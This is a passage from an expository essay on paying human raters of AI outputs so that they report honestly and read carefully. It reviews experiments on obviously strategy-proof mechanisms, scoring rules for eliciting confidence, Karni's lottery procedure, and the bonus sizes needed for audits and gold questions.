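| Serial dictatorship | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The errors in the sealed auction were large, averaging more than the roughly $4 profit that the winner of an ordinary auction could expect if everyone bid honestly. Students improved at the sealed auction with practice, but after five rounds they still made larger errors than beginners in the ascending one. Over all ten rounds, 36% of the sealed serial dictatorships went wrong, compared with 7% of those with an obvious best strategy.

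Li repeated the serial dictatorship with 404 students who played only once, for prizes up to $15. The failure rates were 40% and 8%, so neither higher stakes nor the lack of repetition changed much. A third of the students in the sealed version submitted a wrong list, which cost them $2.30 on average. The most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first and the best one second. Li doesn't say why, but these students may have expected someone else to take the best prize and not wanted to waste their first choice on it. If so, they were acting like raters who try to anticipate the reviewer, reporting what they think will succeed instead of what they prefer.

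Of the three pairs, the serial dictatorship is the closest to a simple rating task, in which someone looks at a few options on a screen and picks one. It also has the widest gap. But besides making honesty obvious, taking turns shows each player exactly which prizes are left. The player then only has to find the largest of up to four dollar amounts, which few people are likely to get wrong.

### How much of the gain comes from obviousness?

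The auctions have a similar problem, because an ascending auction differs from a sealed one in at least three ways. Bidders watch the price climb, they bid while it is climbing, and they see how many rivals are left. Only the second difference makes honesty obviously dominant. To separate these differences, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), whom Li cites in his 2024 review, designed three formats between Li's two. They ran all five in Berlin in late 2017, with 66 to 72 participants in each, and reused Li's random numbers, his screens and a translation of his instructions.

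| Format | When people bid | Do they see rivals drop out? | Is honesty obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Before | No clock | No |
| Sealed, with a replay | Before | No | No |
| Sealed, with a full replay | Before | Yes | No |
| Live, blind | During | No | Yes |
| Live | During | Yes | Yes |

In the replay formats, participants submitted a sealed bid and then watched a price clock rise. The computer withdrew each bidder when the clock reached their bid, and participants couldn't do anything while they watched.

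The results for Li's two original formats matched his almost exactly. After the first three rounds, the replay accounted for about half of the difference in errors between the sealed and live auctions. Live bidding, the one change that makes honesty obvious, accounted for another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for nearly 40%, although it should make no difference to someone who knows what the prize is worth to them. In the plain sealed auction, people gradually learned to bid too much, until about 40% of bids were more than €1 above the bidder's value. That share stayed below 20% in each of the other four formats.

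This is a serious problem for the claim that Li's auction results are due to obviousness, but those percentages leave out the opening rounds. In the first auction, before anyone had seen a result, bids were off by about €6 to €10 in the live formats and €12 to €15 in the sealed ones. The replay formats caught up by the second round, so bidding live saved people one or two rounds of learning. Obviousness may help beginners, or people may have seen live auctions before. The unfamiliar auctions with X support the second explanation, since the live formats had no advantage there even at the start, though by then everyone had played ten ordinary auctions.

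The first round or two might not matter to an auctioneer with regular customers, but they could matter a great deal for raters. The Berlin bidders saw the bids and their own profit after every auction, while a rater can work for months without learning whether honest reporting was the better choice, and in that respect remains in the position of a first-round bidder. Li's one-shot serial dictatorship also gave participants no feedback, and its result suggests the same conclusion. The Berlin experiment did not include serial dictatorships, so it did not test Li's largest result.

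*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) collects later experiments of this kind and groups them by what differed between the two versions. When only obvious strategy-proofness changed, truthful play rose by 23 percentage points in serial dictatorships and by 10 in top trading cycles, a procedure for swapping goods among their owners. Participants did not end up with better objects. That would disappoint an economist who wants goods to reach the right people, but a developer trains the model on the reports themselves, so more truthful reporting would be useful even if raters earned no more. In another version of serial dictatorship, however, where participants pick an object, they received better objects but did not play truthfully more often.

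### An obvious mechanism that did not help

Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, argue that serial dictatorships are too simple to be an ideal test of Li's theory, so they chose a harder problem in which two people divide 20 units and each has an ideal amount. For example, two teaching assistants might divide 20 hours of tutoring, where one would like 17 hours and the other 5. Participants earned $20 for getting their ideal amount and $1 less for every unit above or below it, averaged over 12 periods.

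In such cases, the "uniform rule" gives each person 10 if both want at least 10 or both want at most 10. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets that ideal amount, and the other gets the rest. The assistants above would get 15 and 5. Reporting one's true ideal is a dominant strategy but not an obvious one, because someone who wants 5 could report 5 and get 10, or report 4 and get 5, depending on what the other person reports.

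Brown and colleagues compared four ways of running this rule with 160 participants, who could see both people's ideals. In the direct version, both reported at the same time. In the sequential version, one person reported first, and the other saw that report before making their own. The live-feedback version was like the direct one, except that while choosing, each person saw the other's tentative report and what they themselves would get. Only the reports at the end of the period counted. In the obvious version, both started at 10 and could move one unit at a time until one of them opted out. This version is also one-step simple, in Pycia and Troyan's sense that a participant never needs to plan more than one move ahead.

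| Version | Participants | Games with the intended outcome | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52 | 49% | 35% |
| Sequential | 38 | 54% | 35% (first mover), 37% (second) |
| Obvious | 46 | 44% | at most 46% |
| Live feedback | 24 | 74% | 50% |

The obvious version produced the intended outcome no more often than the direct one, even though 68% of its individual steps were consistent with honesty, about twice the rate of honest reports in the direct version. When the two ideals were on opposite sides of 10, the players needed two to seven correct steps in a row, and mistakes accumulated. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time gets seven in a row right only 70% of the time.

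People made more mistakes on their first move and in deciding when to stop than in between. Only 57% of opening moves were right, and only 61% of those who reached their ideal amount stopped there. People who were moving towards their ideal and hadn't reached it carried on 95% of the time.

Again, people in the direct version often reached the intended outcome through false reports. Two people who want 3 and 4 units, for example, will each get 10 whether they report the truth or any other numbers up to 10. Both people told the truth in only 14% of direct games. The obvious version increased honest reporting by about 10 points. Calling it a failure for a developer's purposes seems too harsh, though most of the reports were still not honest.

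The success of live feedback also calls for some caution. It comes from 24 people in two sessions, and Brown and colleagues ran the obvious version in 2021, almost four years after the other three. Half the reports in the live-feedback version were also false. Participants picked a report that earned them the most they could get, given the other person's report, 88% of the time, but often that report wasn't the true one. They learned what paid by seeing the other person's choice, and the true report was one of several that paid equally well.

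### Explaining the rules instead

If feedback and presentation strongly affect whether people choose the best strategy, a better explanation might be enough, without changing the mechanism. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues tested this on deferred acceptance, the algorithm behind the medical match. Their 542 participants, some Cornell students and others recruited on the online platform Prolific, each competed with three computer players for four prizes. Everyone played the same ten rounds under the same rules, and only the description and training differed.

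The description the researchers thought most promising presents the mechanism as a menu. The computer uses everyone else's rankings to work out a set of "Obtainable Prizes", and the participant gets whichever of these they ranked highest. This makes the case for honesty simple, because participants can't change the menu with their ranking, and an honest ranking gets them their favourite item from it. *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* proposes a similar description for any strategy-proof mechanism.

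Gonczarowski and colleagues compared five groups. The first read a menu description that didn't explain how the computer draws up the menu, and the second read one that explained this in detail. The third read a traditional account of the algorithm, the fourth read a textbook definition of strategy-proofness in plain English, and the fifth was told almost nothing. None of the descriptions advised people how to rank. Afterwards, everyone took a test on whether misreporting could ever help.

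| Description | Score on the test | Rankings in order of value |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Traditional account of the algorithm | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with the full algorithm | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Menu only | 71% | 59% |

Knowing how the algorithm works hardly helped. After training, 76% of those who received the traditional account could correctly calculate the outcome of a new case on the first attempt, yet their test scores were barely higher than those of people who had learned nothing. Many of the questions were yes-or-no, so neither group did much better than guessing. This fits Li's theorem that a partial description can be enough to show that honesty is best, and it suggests that the extra detail may even make this harder to see. A platform that wants raters to trust its pay rule would probably do better to tell them what their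 answer can and can't affect than to publish the formula.

The menu description raised understanding by 17 points but honest rankings by only 11, and the distributions of honest play did not differ much across the five groups. Honest ranking seems to jump once understanding passes a threshold. People who scored below about 75% on the test of understanding ranked honestly roughly half the time, and those who scored 70% did hardly better than those who scored 50%. Most people who scored above about 80% ranked honestly in 80% to 100% of rounds. People may need to grasp the idea fully before it changes their behaviour. Or careful people may do well at both the test and the game, since the experiment did not randomly assign levels of understanding.

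Describing a menu to people seems to prevent far fewer errors than letting them choose from one. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) points out that the usual description of a serial dictatorship is already a menu description, because each person gets their favourite among the items that are left. Students in Li's experiment read instructions of this kind for the sealed version, and 29% of their lists still contained errors. Other students saw the actual menu and clicked on a prize, and they made almost no errors.

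### From dollar prizes to judgements of AI outputs

None of the participants in these experiments judged AI outputs, so any lesson for raters is an extrapolation. Offering a real menu has the best support. The two tickets that let a rater bet on the pharmacist's verdict come close to Li's obvious serial dictatorship, since the rater picks once and gets what they picked. But Li's students saw each prize's value on the screen and only had to compare 75 cents with a dollar, whereas a rater has to read two answers about drug interactions before knowing which ticket is worth more. The experiments measure whether people act on a value they already know, not whether they will make the effort to find it out.

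The case for breaking a decision into steps is weaker. An ascending auction does this successfully, but its bidders mostly repeat the same choice until the price reaches a number they already have in mind. The uniform-rationing experiment suggests using few steps and paying particular attention to the first step and to the point where people should stop. Comparing two answers needs only one step.

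Feedback produced the largest improvements in both Berlin and the rationing experiment, but it is difficult to give to raters. Showing them one another's tentative answers would invite copying, and the developer wants independent judgements. A safer equivalent of the Berlin replay would be to show a rater, after the pharmacist's verdict, what each of the two tickets would have paid. This is only possible on items that somebody checks, and it teaches raters whatever the checker rewards. If the pharmacist favours confident prose, raters will learn to favour it too.

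A rating platform would probably see weaker results than the published ones, because most participants were university students. Gonczarowski and colleagues found that participants on Prolific, who have more in common with raters, understood less than those at Cornell and were less affected by the descriptions. The experimenters also kept their promises, and participants had little reason to doubt that they would. A rater who has heard of platforms closing accounts and withholding pay may still wonder which of two tickets the platform wants them to choose, even when the payouts are printed on both.

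## How can raters be asked how sure they are?

A rater who takes the "correct" ticket, which pays $1 if the pharmacist finds the model's answer correct, reveals only that they think this verdict is more likely than the other. Someone who is 55% sure takes the same ticket as someone who is 99% sure, so the developer can't tell them apart.

The lost information matters most when raters disagree. Suppose one rater is 95% sure that the answer about the two medicines is correct, and two others each think it is 60% likely to be incorrect. A majority vote gives "incorrect". But suppose the developer started with no view either way, the raters formed their opinions on separate evidence, and they are well calibrated, meaning that verdicts they call 95% likely turn out right 95% of the time. The developer can then multiply their odds:

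$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 8.4$$

Odds of 8.4 to 1 mean an 89% chance that the answer is correct, so the one confident rater outweighs the other two. Real raters read the same text and share some mistakes, so a developer should not fully trust this calculation. Still, any way of weighting judgements needs numbers that the raters believe. A rater who says 95% to look competent, or 70% to be on the safe side, shifts the result as much as one who honestly reports the same number.

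### Paying for a probability

The simplest idea is to pay raters in proportion to their stated confidence. A rater reports a probability $q$ that the answer is correct and earns $q$ dollars if the pharmacist judges it correct and $1-q$ dollars if not. Someone who is 80% sure then earns 68 cents on average by reporting 80%, but 80 cents by claiming to be certain. Under this rule, anyone who is more or less than 50% sure earns the most on average by exaggerating to 100% or 0%.

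A proper scoring rule is a payment whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the one the person believes. The best known is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Brier introduced in 1950. With a maximum of $1, it pays $1-(1-q)^2$ if the pharmacist finds the answer correct and $1-q^2$ if not. A rater who believes the probability is $p$ can expect

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-q^2] \;=\; 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

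The report $q$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $q=p$ and otherwise reduces the payment by $(q-p)^2$. So raters earn the most by reporting their true belief $p$.

When a rater raises the reported probability $q$ slightly, the payment rises at a rate of $2(1-q)$ if the answer is correct and falls at a rate of $2q$ if it is incorrect. A rater who is 80% sure and reports 80% has an expected gain of $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ and an expected loss of $0.2 \times 1.6 = 0.32$ from going higher, so the two cancel. The gain is larger at any report below 80% and the loss is larger at any report above it, so this rater's expected payment is highest at 80%.

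This argument assumes that the rater is risk-neutral, caring only about average earnings. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who is 80% sure and says so earns either 96 cents or 36 cents, for an average of 84 cents. Reporting 50% earns 75 cents whatever happens, and a cautious rater may want to give up a few cents on average for a steadier income. If the same rater valued money by its square root, a standard way to model mild caution, the best report would be about 74%. As Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) recount in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, economists noticed long ago that reports tended to drift towards the middle, and they came to blame risk aversion.

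### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, was meant to solve this problem. It uses the same formulas, but the score is the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. Because the rater gets either the prize or nothing, a higher chance of winning is better for cautious people and gamblers alike, so honesty is the best strategy for anyone who wants the best chance of winning.

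The next table gives the chances for some possible reports. The last column combines them for a rater who is 80% sure the answer is correct.

| Stated probability that the answer is correct | Chance of the prize if it is correct | Chance of the prize if it is incorrect | Overall chance for a rater who is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
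| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A platform can run the rule without showing anyone a formula. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the pharmacist finds the answer correct, the rater wins when their report is above the smaller number. If the pharmacist finds it incorrect, the rater wins when their report is below the larger one. The rater's chances of winning are then exactly those in the table.

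The last column also shows a weakness, because a rater loses little by understating their confidence. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the rater's chance of winning from 84% to 83%, and reporting 60% lowers it to 80%. With a $1 prize, these lies cost the rater one cent and four cents on average. Understating also improves the rater's chances if the pharmacist disagrees, since a report of 70% then gives a 51% chance of the prize, compared with 36% for the honest report.

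The insurance becomes more tempting as the rater becomes more certain. Someone who is 99% sure but says 89% raises their chance from 2% to 21% if they are wrong, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if they are right. The developer loses far more than the rater, because the reported odds fall from 99:1 to about 8:1.

A larger prize would raise the cost of lying in proportion. With $100 at stake, a rater who believes 80% but reports 70% would lose $1 on average. But under any smooth proper scoring rule, small departures from the honest report barely change the expected payment.

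### What people did when they saw the numbers

Danz and colleagues tested whether people report honestly under the binarized rule. To know what each participant believed, they asked about odds they had just announced. For example, they told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a red urn had an 8 in 10 chance of being selected and a blue urn had a 2 in 10 chance, then asked how likely it was that the selected urn was red. The honest answer was 8 in 10. Each student did this for ten pairs of urns, with a prize of $8.

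The groups had about 60 students each and faced the same rule. The researchers truthfully told all of them that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of the prize, and varied only the further details.

| What students learned about their chances of the prize | False reports | False reports when the odds were not 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full numbers for any report they considered, and the chances they earned after each round | 41.5% | 52.8% |
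| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only the chances they earned after each round: rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Only the chances they earned after each round: rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| A description of the random draws, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| None of these details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the full numbers misreported almost twice as often as those who saw none. Only 15% of the students with full numbers were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those without numbers. The false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, which is too much to be rounding error.

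Many of the reports moved towards 50%. When the odds were uneven, students with full numbers shifted 28% of their reports towards 50% and 17% towards the nearer extreme. Among students without numbers, the shares were 6% and 11%. The gap between 28% and 17% is borderline statistically significant, but the difference between the groups is clear. One student explained that reporting 50:50 gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was, and that they had mostly stuck to that.

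This student blamed an aversion to risk, which shouldn't matter under the binarized rule. In a separate test, students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. The calculator reduced false reports, so some students evidently had trouble combining the two chances into one. In a rough split, Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the false reports at uneven odds to this difficulty, 38% to the task itself (since many students who weren't given numbers also misreported) and the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives, possibly a wish for insurance. In another test, they dropped the question about beliefs and let people choose a pair of chances from a list. The large majority did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

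Danz and colleagues conclude that the rule is not behaviourally incentive-compatible, meaning that its incentives fail to make real people report honestly, even if they would work for an ideal participant. The dollar version of the quadratic rule also produced more false reports at uneven odds when people saw the numbers (39.2%) than when they didn't (25.6%). In a later review, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson extend the conclusion to the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs.

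Reading odds off a screen is much easier than judging a medical answer. Danz and colleagues also gave their students a harder task. The students drew two balls from the selected urn, one at a time, and revised their estimates after each draw. With full numbers, a third of the estimates were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with roughly a quarter in most of the other conditions. Where the correct answer was moderately far from 50%, students with full numbers answered exactly 50% four times as often as those without (11.6% against 2.9%). The effect on honesty seems to extend to beliefs that take some effort to form, though it is smaller there, and harder to measure because nobody knows what each student really thought.

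In a further experiment on people's beliefs about themselves, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara added numbers in a tournament and then stated how likely they were to have come first in their group of four. Among those who did not see the chances, men rated their probability of winning 15 percentage points higher than did women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The men's beliefs had been further from the centre, so they had more room to move towards it.

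That result is worrying for a developer who wants to weight judgements, because weighting depends on the differences between raters. In the urn experiment, Danz and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which each report is a mixture of the true odds and 50%. The 50% figure made up 29% of the mixture when the true odds were 20% or 80%, and 15% when they were 30% or 70%. At those rates, raters with beliefs of 80% and 70% would report 71% and 67% on average, and a ten-point difference in confidence would shrink to four.

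In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the drift towards the centre and found that it survived further checks. They reanalysed the original laboratory data, so their report shows that the statistics are sound but not that other people would behave the same way.

### Should a platform hide the numbers?

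A platform could tell raters that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize, without explaining the payment rule. In the urn experiment this worked better than full information, and only one of the 60 students who saw no details asked for them at the end, although the instructions offered them. Danz and colleagues are still uneasy about this approach, because economists pay people for honest answers to avoid relying on trust, and hiding the payment rule means relying on it again.

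Hiding the numbers is arguably fair, because the statement is true, the honest rater has the best chance of winning, and the platform can give the formula to anyone who asks. But some people who saw the numbers preferred the insurance, and hiding the numbers gets reports that these people might not have chosen to give. Raters also depend on this income, unlike students who spend an hour in a laboratory. A rater who can't inspect the rule can't tell whether the platform's promise is true or the platform is mistaken, as the organisers of the American medical match once were.

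Even if hiding the numbers from raters is fair, it probably won't keep them honest for long. The students who saw only their earned chances after each round started out as honest as those who saw nothing, but within four rounds they were misreporting as often as those who saw the full numbers. A rater does far more than four items, sees what each one pays and can compare notes with others. The platform could also hide the pay for each item, but raters already complain about opaque pay.

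Feedback had the opposite effect in the Berlin auctions, where people learned to bid honestly, probably in part because those who bid too much sometimes saw a loss. But someone who honestly reports 80% sees a disappointing 36% chance one time in five, while reporting 70% instead lowers their average chance too little to notice in ten rounds or even a hundred.

Describing the random draws without giving the chances seems more defensible than saying nothing about them, because a rater who cares enough can work out the numbers. It also led to almost as few false reports. But Danz and colleagues doubt that the students understood the incentives from the description, and these students never saw the chances they had earned. Raters who did see them would presumably learn to hedge too. It might be better to find a rule that still works when people understand it.

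### A ticket against a lottery

The economist Edi Karni proposed a different procedure in 2009. Suppose the rater holds the "correct" ticket, and a computer offers to swap it for a lottery that pays the same $1 with a known chance. A rater who is 80% sure should swap if that chance is above 80% and keep the ticket if it is below. The chance at which they would stop swapping is their belief.

In the direct version, the rater states that number, and the computer then draws the lottery's chance at random between 0% and 100%. The rater gets the lottery if the draw is above the stated number and keeps the ticket otherwise. A rater who is 80% sure always gets the better of the two by reporting 80%. Reporting 70% changes the result only when the draw falls between 70% and 80%, and the rater then gets, say, a 75% lottery instead of an 80% ticket. Reporting 90% changes it only when the draw falls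 between 80% and 90%, and the rater then keeps the 80% ticket instead of getting, say, an 85% lottery.

This is easier to explain than squared errors, and risk aversion again doesn't matter. The penalties are smaller still, however. A rater who believes $p$ and reports $q$ has an overall chance of

$$q\,p + \frac{1-q^2}{2} \;=\; \frac{1+p^2}{2} - \frac{(q-p)^2}{2},$$

so a false report costs exactly half as much as under the binarized rule. For a rater who is 80% sure, honesty gives an 82% chance and a report of 70% gives 81.5%. If Karni's procedure produces more honest reports, it must be because people can see why honesty is best, and not because lying is expensive.

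Karni also described a version with an ascending clock. The computer draws its secret number, and the screen counts up from 0 to that number. If the rater presses a button before the count stops, they get the lottery whose chance of winning is the secret number. If the count stops first, they keep the ticket. A rater who is 80% sure does best by pressing the button at 80.

Tsakas found no obviously dominant strategy in this version, although it resembles the ascending auction. When the screen shows 30, the same rater could press the button and get a lottery with a 100% chance, if the secret number is 100. If the rater waits, the count could stop at 31, which leaves the rater with an 80% ticket. The best result of pressing too early is therefore better than the worst result of waiting. Waiting is still the better strategy, because a rater who waits until 80 also gets the 100% lottery if the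 secret number is 100, but seeing this takes contingent reasoning about the secret number.

Tsakas's descending version avoids this problem and can measure beliefs as finely as the designer likes. For the medicine question, a descending clock could work like this:

1. The rater holds the "correct" ticket. The computer secretly picks one of the numbers 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100, and the screen shows 100.
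2. The rater either keeps the ticket, which ends the procedure, or waits. If the rater waits and the secret number is the one on the screen, the rater gets a lottery with that chance of winning. If it isn't, the screen drops by 5 and the rater chooses again.
3. At 100, 95, 90 and 85, a rater who is 80% sure waits. Each time, waiting leads either to a lottery that is better than the ticket or to the next screen, where the ticket is still available.
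4. At 80, the rater keeps the ticket. No lottery that could still come up is better, and most are worse.

At every screen above 80, a rater who waits and plans to keep the ticket at 80 gets the ticket at worst, while a rater who keeps it early gets only the ticket. At 80, keeping the ticket guarantees an 80% chance, and waiting can't do better. Honesty is therefore obviously dominant, as long as we count the ticket itself as an outcome, as we did in the two-ticket scheme. The rater doesn't need a long plan either, because above 80, waiting for one more screen and then keeping the ticket is never worse than keeping it now.

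The developer learns from step 4 that the rater's belief is between 80% and 85%. But if the secret number is 90, the clock stops there, and the developer learns only that the rater is at most 90% sure. The clock stops too early for 20% of the items on which a rater is 80% sure, and for 40% of those on which a rater is 60% sure. Because answers are lost most often when raters are unsure, averaging the remaining ones would overestimate the group's confidence. Choosing low secret numbers more often would save more answers, but raters would then lose even less by reporting falsely near the top. A rater who handles hundreds of items may also get tired of pressing "wait".

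### Does the clock help?

In *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, Hao and Houser (2011) compared Karni's ascending clock with his direct version. Their 130 students at George Mason University saw a bag with two or three white chips out of ten. A second bag had between one and nine white chips, but the students didn't know how many. Drawing a white chip paid $10 and a black one paid $1. In the direct version, students wrote down how many white chips the second bag would need before they would switch to it. In the clock version, the screen counted up by one every five seconds, and students pressed a key to switch. The instructions never mentioned probability.

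On the first attempt, 47% of the students in the direct version gave a best answer, compared with 64% of those whose answers the clock recorded. The difference is just short of statistically significant by the usual standard. In a surprise second round, the two versions were about equal, at 57% and 60%.

The clock recorded answers from only 61% of the students in the first round, because it stopped before the others pressed the key. This partly explains its advantage. A confused student who plans to press the key at a random number will often choose a high one, and the clock will probably stop before reaching it. Hao and Houser show that if confused answers are spread evenly over the range, this filtering makes the clock more accurate only when the true belief is below 50%. They chose true values of 20% and 30%, and acknowledge that this favoured the clock.

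To check for other causes, they applied the same filter to the direct answers on a computer. The results still differed: the most common filtered answer was 10%, while the most common clock answer was 30%. So people also seem to have decided differently when they watched a clock. Obvious dominance can't explain this, because the experiment used the ascending version, a decade before Tsakas published the descending one. As in Berlin, a clock may help for reasons other than the one in Li's theory.

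### Simply asking

A platform could also pay a flat fee and ask raters how sure they are. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared this with two methods in which pay depends on the answer: the binarized rule and essentially Karni's direct version, which they call the stochastic Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Their participants were online, as most raters are.

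Both paid methods took more time and effort than simply asking, and neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors, and Karni's method led to a smaller increase in errors. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities did better than others with Karni's method, but not with the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research network that published the paper, participants who found Karni's method hard often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule.

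Older results are similar, with one exception. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared unpaid answers with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. The unpaid answers were just as accurate, but the paid ones better predicted what the participants did in the game. If people act on what they believe, this is some evidence that payment brought the reports closer to their beliefs.

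Banko-Ferran and colleagues studied induced beliefs, as their paper's title indicates, so the experimenter gave participants the odds. People who already know the odds have little reason to misreport them when paid a flat fee. Raters, however, must do the reading before they have a probability to report, and a flat fee doesn't reward that work. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using complicated payments to get people to report a belief, but much weaker evidence against paying them for the work of forming one.

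### How much precision is worth having?

For a rater who has read the answer and is 80% sure, the loss from lying depends heavily on how many confidence levels the platform offers. The middle row of this table applies the binarized rule with only three levels. The last column compares the rater's chance of winning with that of someone who skips the answer and has no idea which verdict is right. All figures assume the same prize.

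| What the rater reports | Cost of the least bad false report | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|
| A probability in steps of 10 points, under the binarized rule | 1 point | 9 points |
| 50%, 75% or 100%, under the binarized rule | 3.75 points | 8.75 points |
| One of two tickets | 60 points | 30 points |

With two tickets, a false report reduces the chance of the prize from 80% to 20%, and reading raises it from 50% to 80%. Under the binarized rule, a rater who always reports 50% without reading has a 75% chance of the prize. A developer who asks for a precise probability therefore weakens raters' incentives both to be honest and to read.

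Using a few confidence levels is a reasonable compromise, but the payments still have to make honest answers the best choice. Under Wen and colleagues' payment rule for judging programs, claiming certainty was the best choice even for a rater who thought both answers equally likely. The rule paid $2 for "unsure" and would have had to pay at least $5 to make it the best answer in that case. Designers are tempted to set that payment low because a high one would lead raters who haven't read anything to choose "unsure".

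A platform can also reduce Karni's procedure to a single choice. The computer shows its number first, and the rater picks either the ticket or, for example, a 75% lottery, and gets whichever they pick. They don't have to state a number or watch a clock. One such choice reveals little about one person, but the platform can vary the lottery across raters. Suppose ten raters see lotteries of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and all of them are 80% sure that the answer is correct. The eight who see lotteries of 75% or less keep the ticket and the other two take the lottery, so the share who keep the ticket equals their belief. If the raters disagree, the share estimates their average belief with some error. This extends Karni's idea to groups of raters, and none of the experiments above tested it. It needs several raters per item, and on average it rewards reading only half as well as the binarized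 rule, so it would suit a sample of items better than the whole queue.

For most rating work, the evidence seems to favour a paid choice between two tickets, followed by an unpaid question about confidence. The tickets give raters a reason to read and to pick the side they believe, and raters have no financial reason to hedge on the confidence question because their pay doesn't depend on it. But nothing rewards a careful answer to that question, and raters may still inflate their confidence if confident answers count for more in training or if reviewers think less of raters who express doubt. Paying for full probabilities makes more sense with a small group of trained experts. Hao and Houser recommend the direct version for them, since it records every answer and there is time to teach them how it works.

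## What can be done when some answers can be checked?

The two tickets are worth something only if somebody eventually checks the answer, and a pharmacist's time costs more than most raters'. So a developer will usually check a small share of items and base the bonus on those. The developer can mix in gold questions, whose answers it already knows, or run an audit by sending a random sample of finished items to a slower, better-informed panel. Gold questions are cheap because hundreds of raters can answer the same ones, but this also gives raters a chance to recognise them. Raters can't recognise audited items, because the developer picks them only after they have been answered, but the panel has to do new work for each one.

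### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose that reading an item properly takes effort the rater values at 20 cents. A rater who doesn't read matches the panel's verdict 50% of the time, and one who reads matches it 80% of the time. If the panel checks a share $s$ of the items and each match earns a bonus $b$, reading is worth the effort when

$$s \times b \times (0.80 - 0.50) \;\ge\; \$0.20.$$

With 5% of items checked, the bonus must be at least $13.33 per match. The last column of the table shows what happens if reading raises the chance of a match only to 60%, as it might on a harder item.

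| Share of items checked | Smallest bonus per match, if reading gives 80% | Smallest bonus per match, if reading gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $66.67 | $200.00 |
| 5% | $13.33 | $40.00 |
| 10% | $6.67 | $20.00 |
| 20% | $3.33 | $10.00 |
| 100% | $0.67 | $2.00 |

Checking fewer items saves the panel's time but doesn't reduce the total paid in bonuses. In the middle column, a careful rater earns an average bonus of 53 cents per item whatever share of items the panel checks, and a rater who flips coins earns 33 cents. The developer could in principle recover those 33 cents by lowering the base pay, but only if the base pay is high enough to cut.

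The share of items checked affects how much a rater's results depend on luck. If the panel checks five of every 100 items, a careful rater matches it on four of those five on average. But 26% of the time he or she matches it on three or fewer, and 19% of the time a rater who flips a coin matches it on four or five. After a few hundred items, many raters could reasonably conclude that reading the items makes no difference.

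### When careful people disagree

An 80% match rate is only possible if the rater and the panel would usually agree after careful reading. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how often a rater and an expert choose the same answer. Let $\eta$ be the share of items on which the rater takes care, with coin flips on the rest. If a careful rater prefers Answer A with probability $p$ and the expert prefers it with probability $p_e$, they agree with probability

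$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12).$$

A rater who always takes care agrees with the expert 82% of the time when both probabilities are 90%, but only 52% of the time when both are 60%, which is barely better than flipping a coin. In the 60% case, with 5% of items checked, the bonus would have to be $200 per match to make reading worthwhile.

The same weak signal makes it hard to find out who is careful. Liu and colleagues calculated how many items an auditor would have to examine to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. For three of four preference datasets, the auditor would need 100 to 500 items per rater, even knowing the true preference probabilities. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, the experts might have to examine several hundred of them. The same money could pay the experts to do the labelling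 themselves, but then somebody would have to assess the experts.

Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some items twice and checking whether they give the same answer. The two answers agree with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta(1-\delta)/2$, where $\eta$ measures how careful the rater is and $\delta$ allows for careful raters sometimes changing their answers. If $\delta$ is 2%, a fully careful rater ($\eta = 1$) agrees with themselves 99% of the time, even on items where an expert would disagree with them. The check needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. However, the formula assumes that careless raters answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and someone who always picks what reviewers like may be too. Repeated items can therefore catch random clicking, but a bonus for consistency could also pay raters who use these shortcuts instead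 of reporting honestly.

### Paying per match or for passing a threshold

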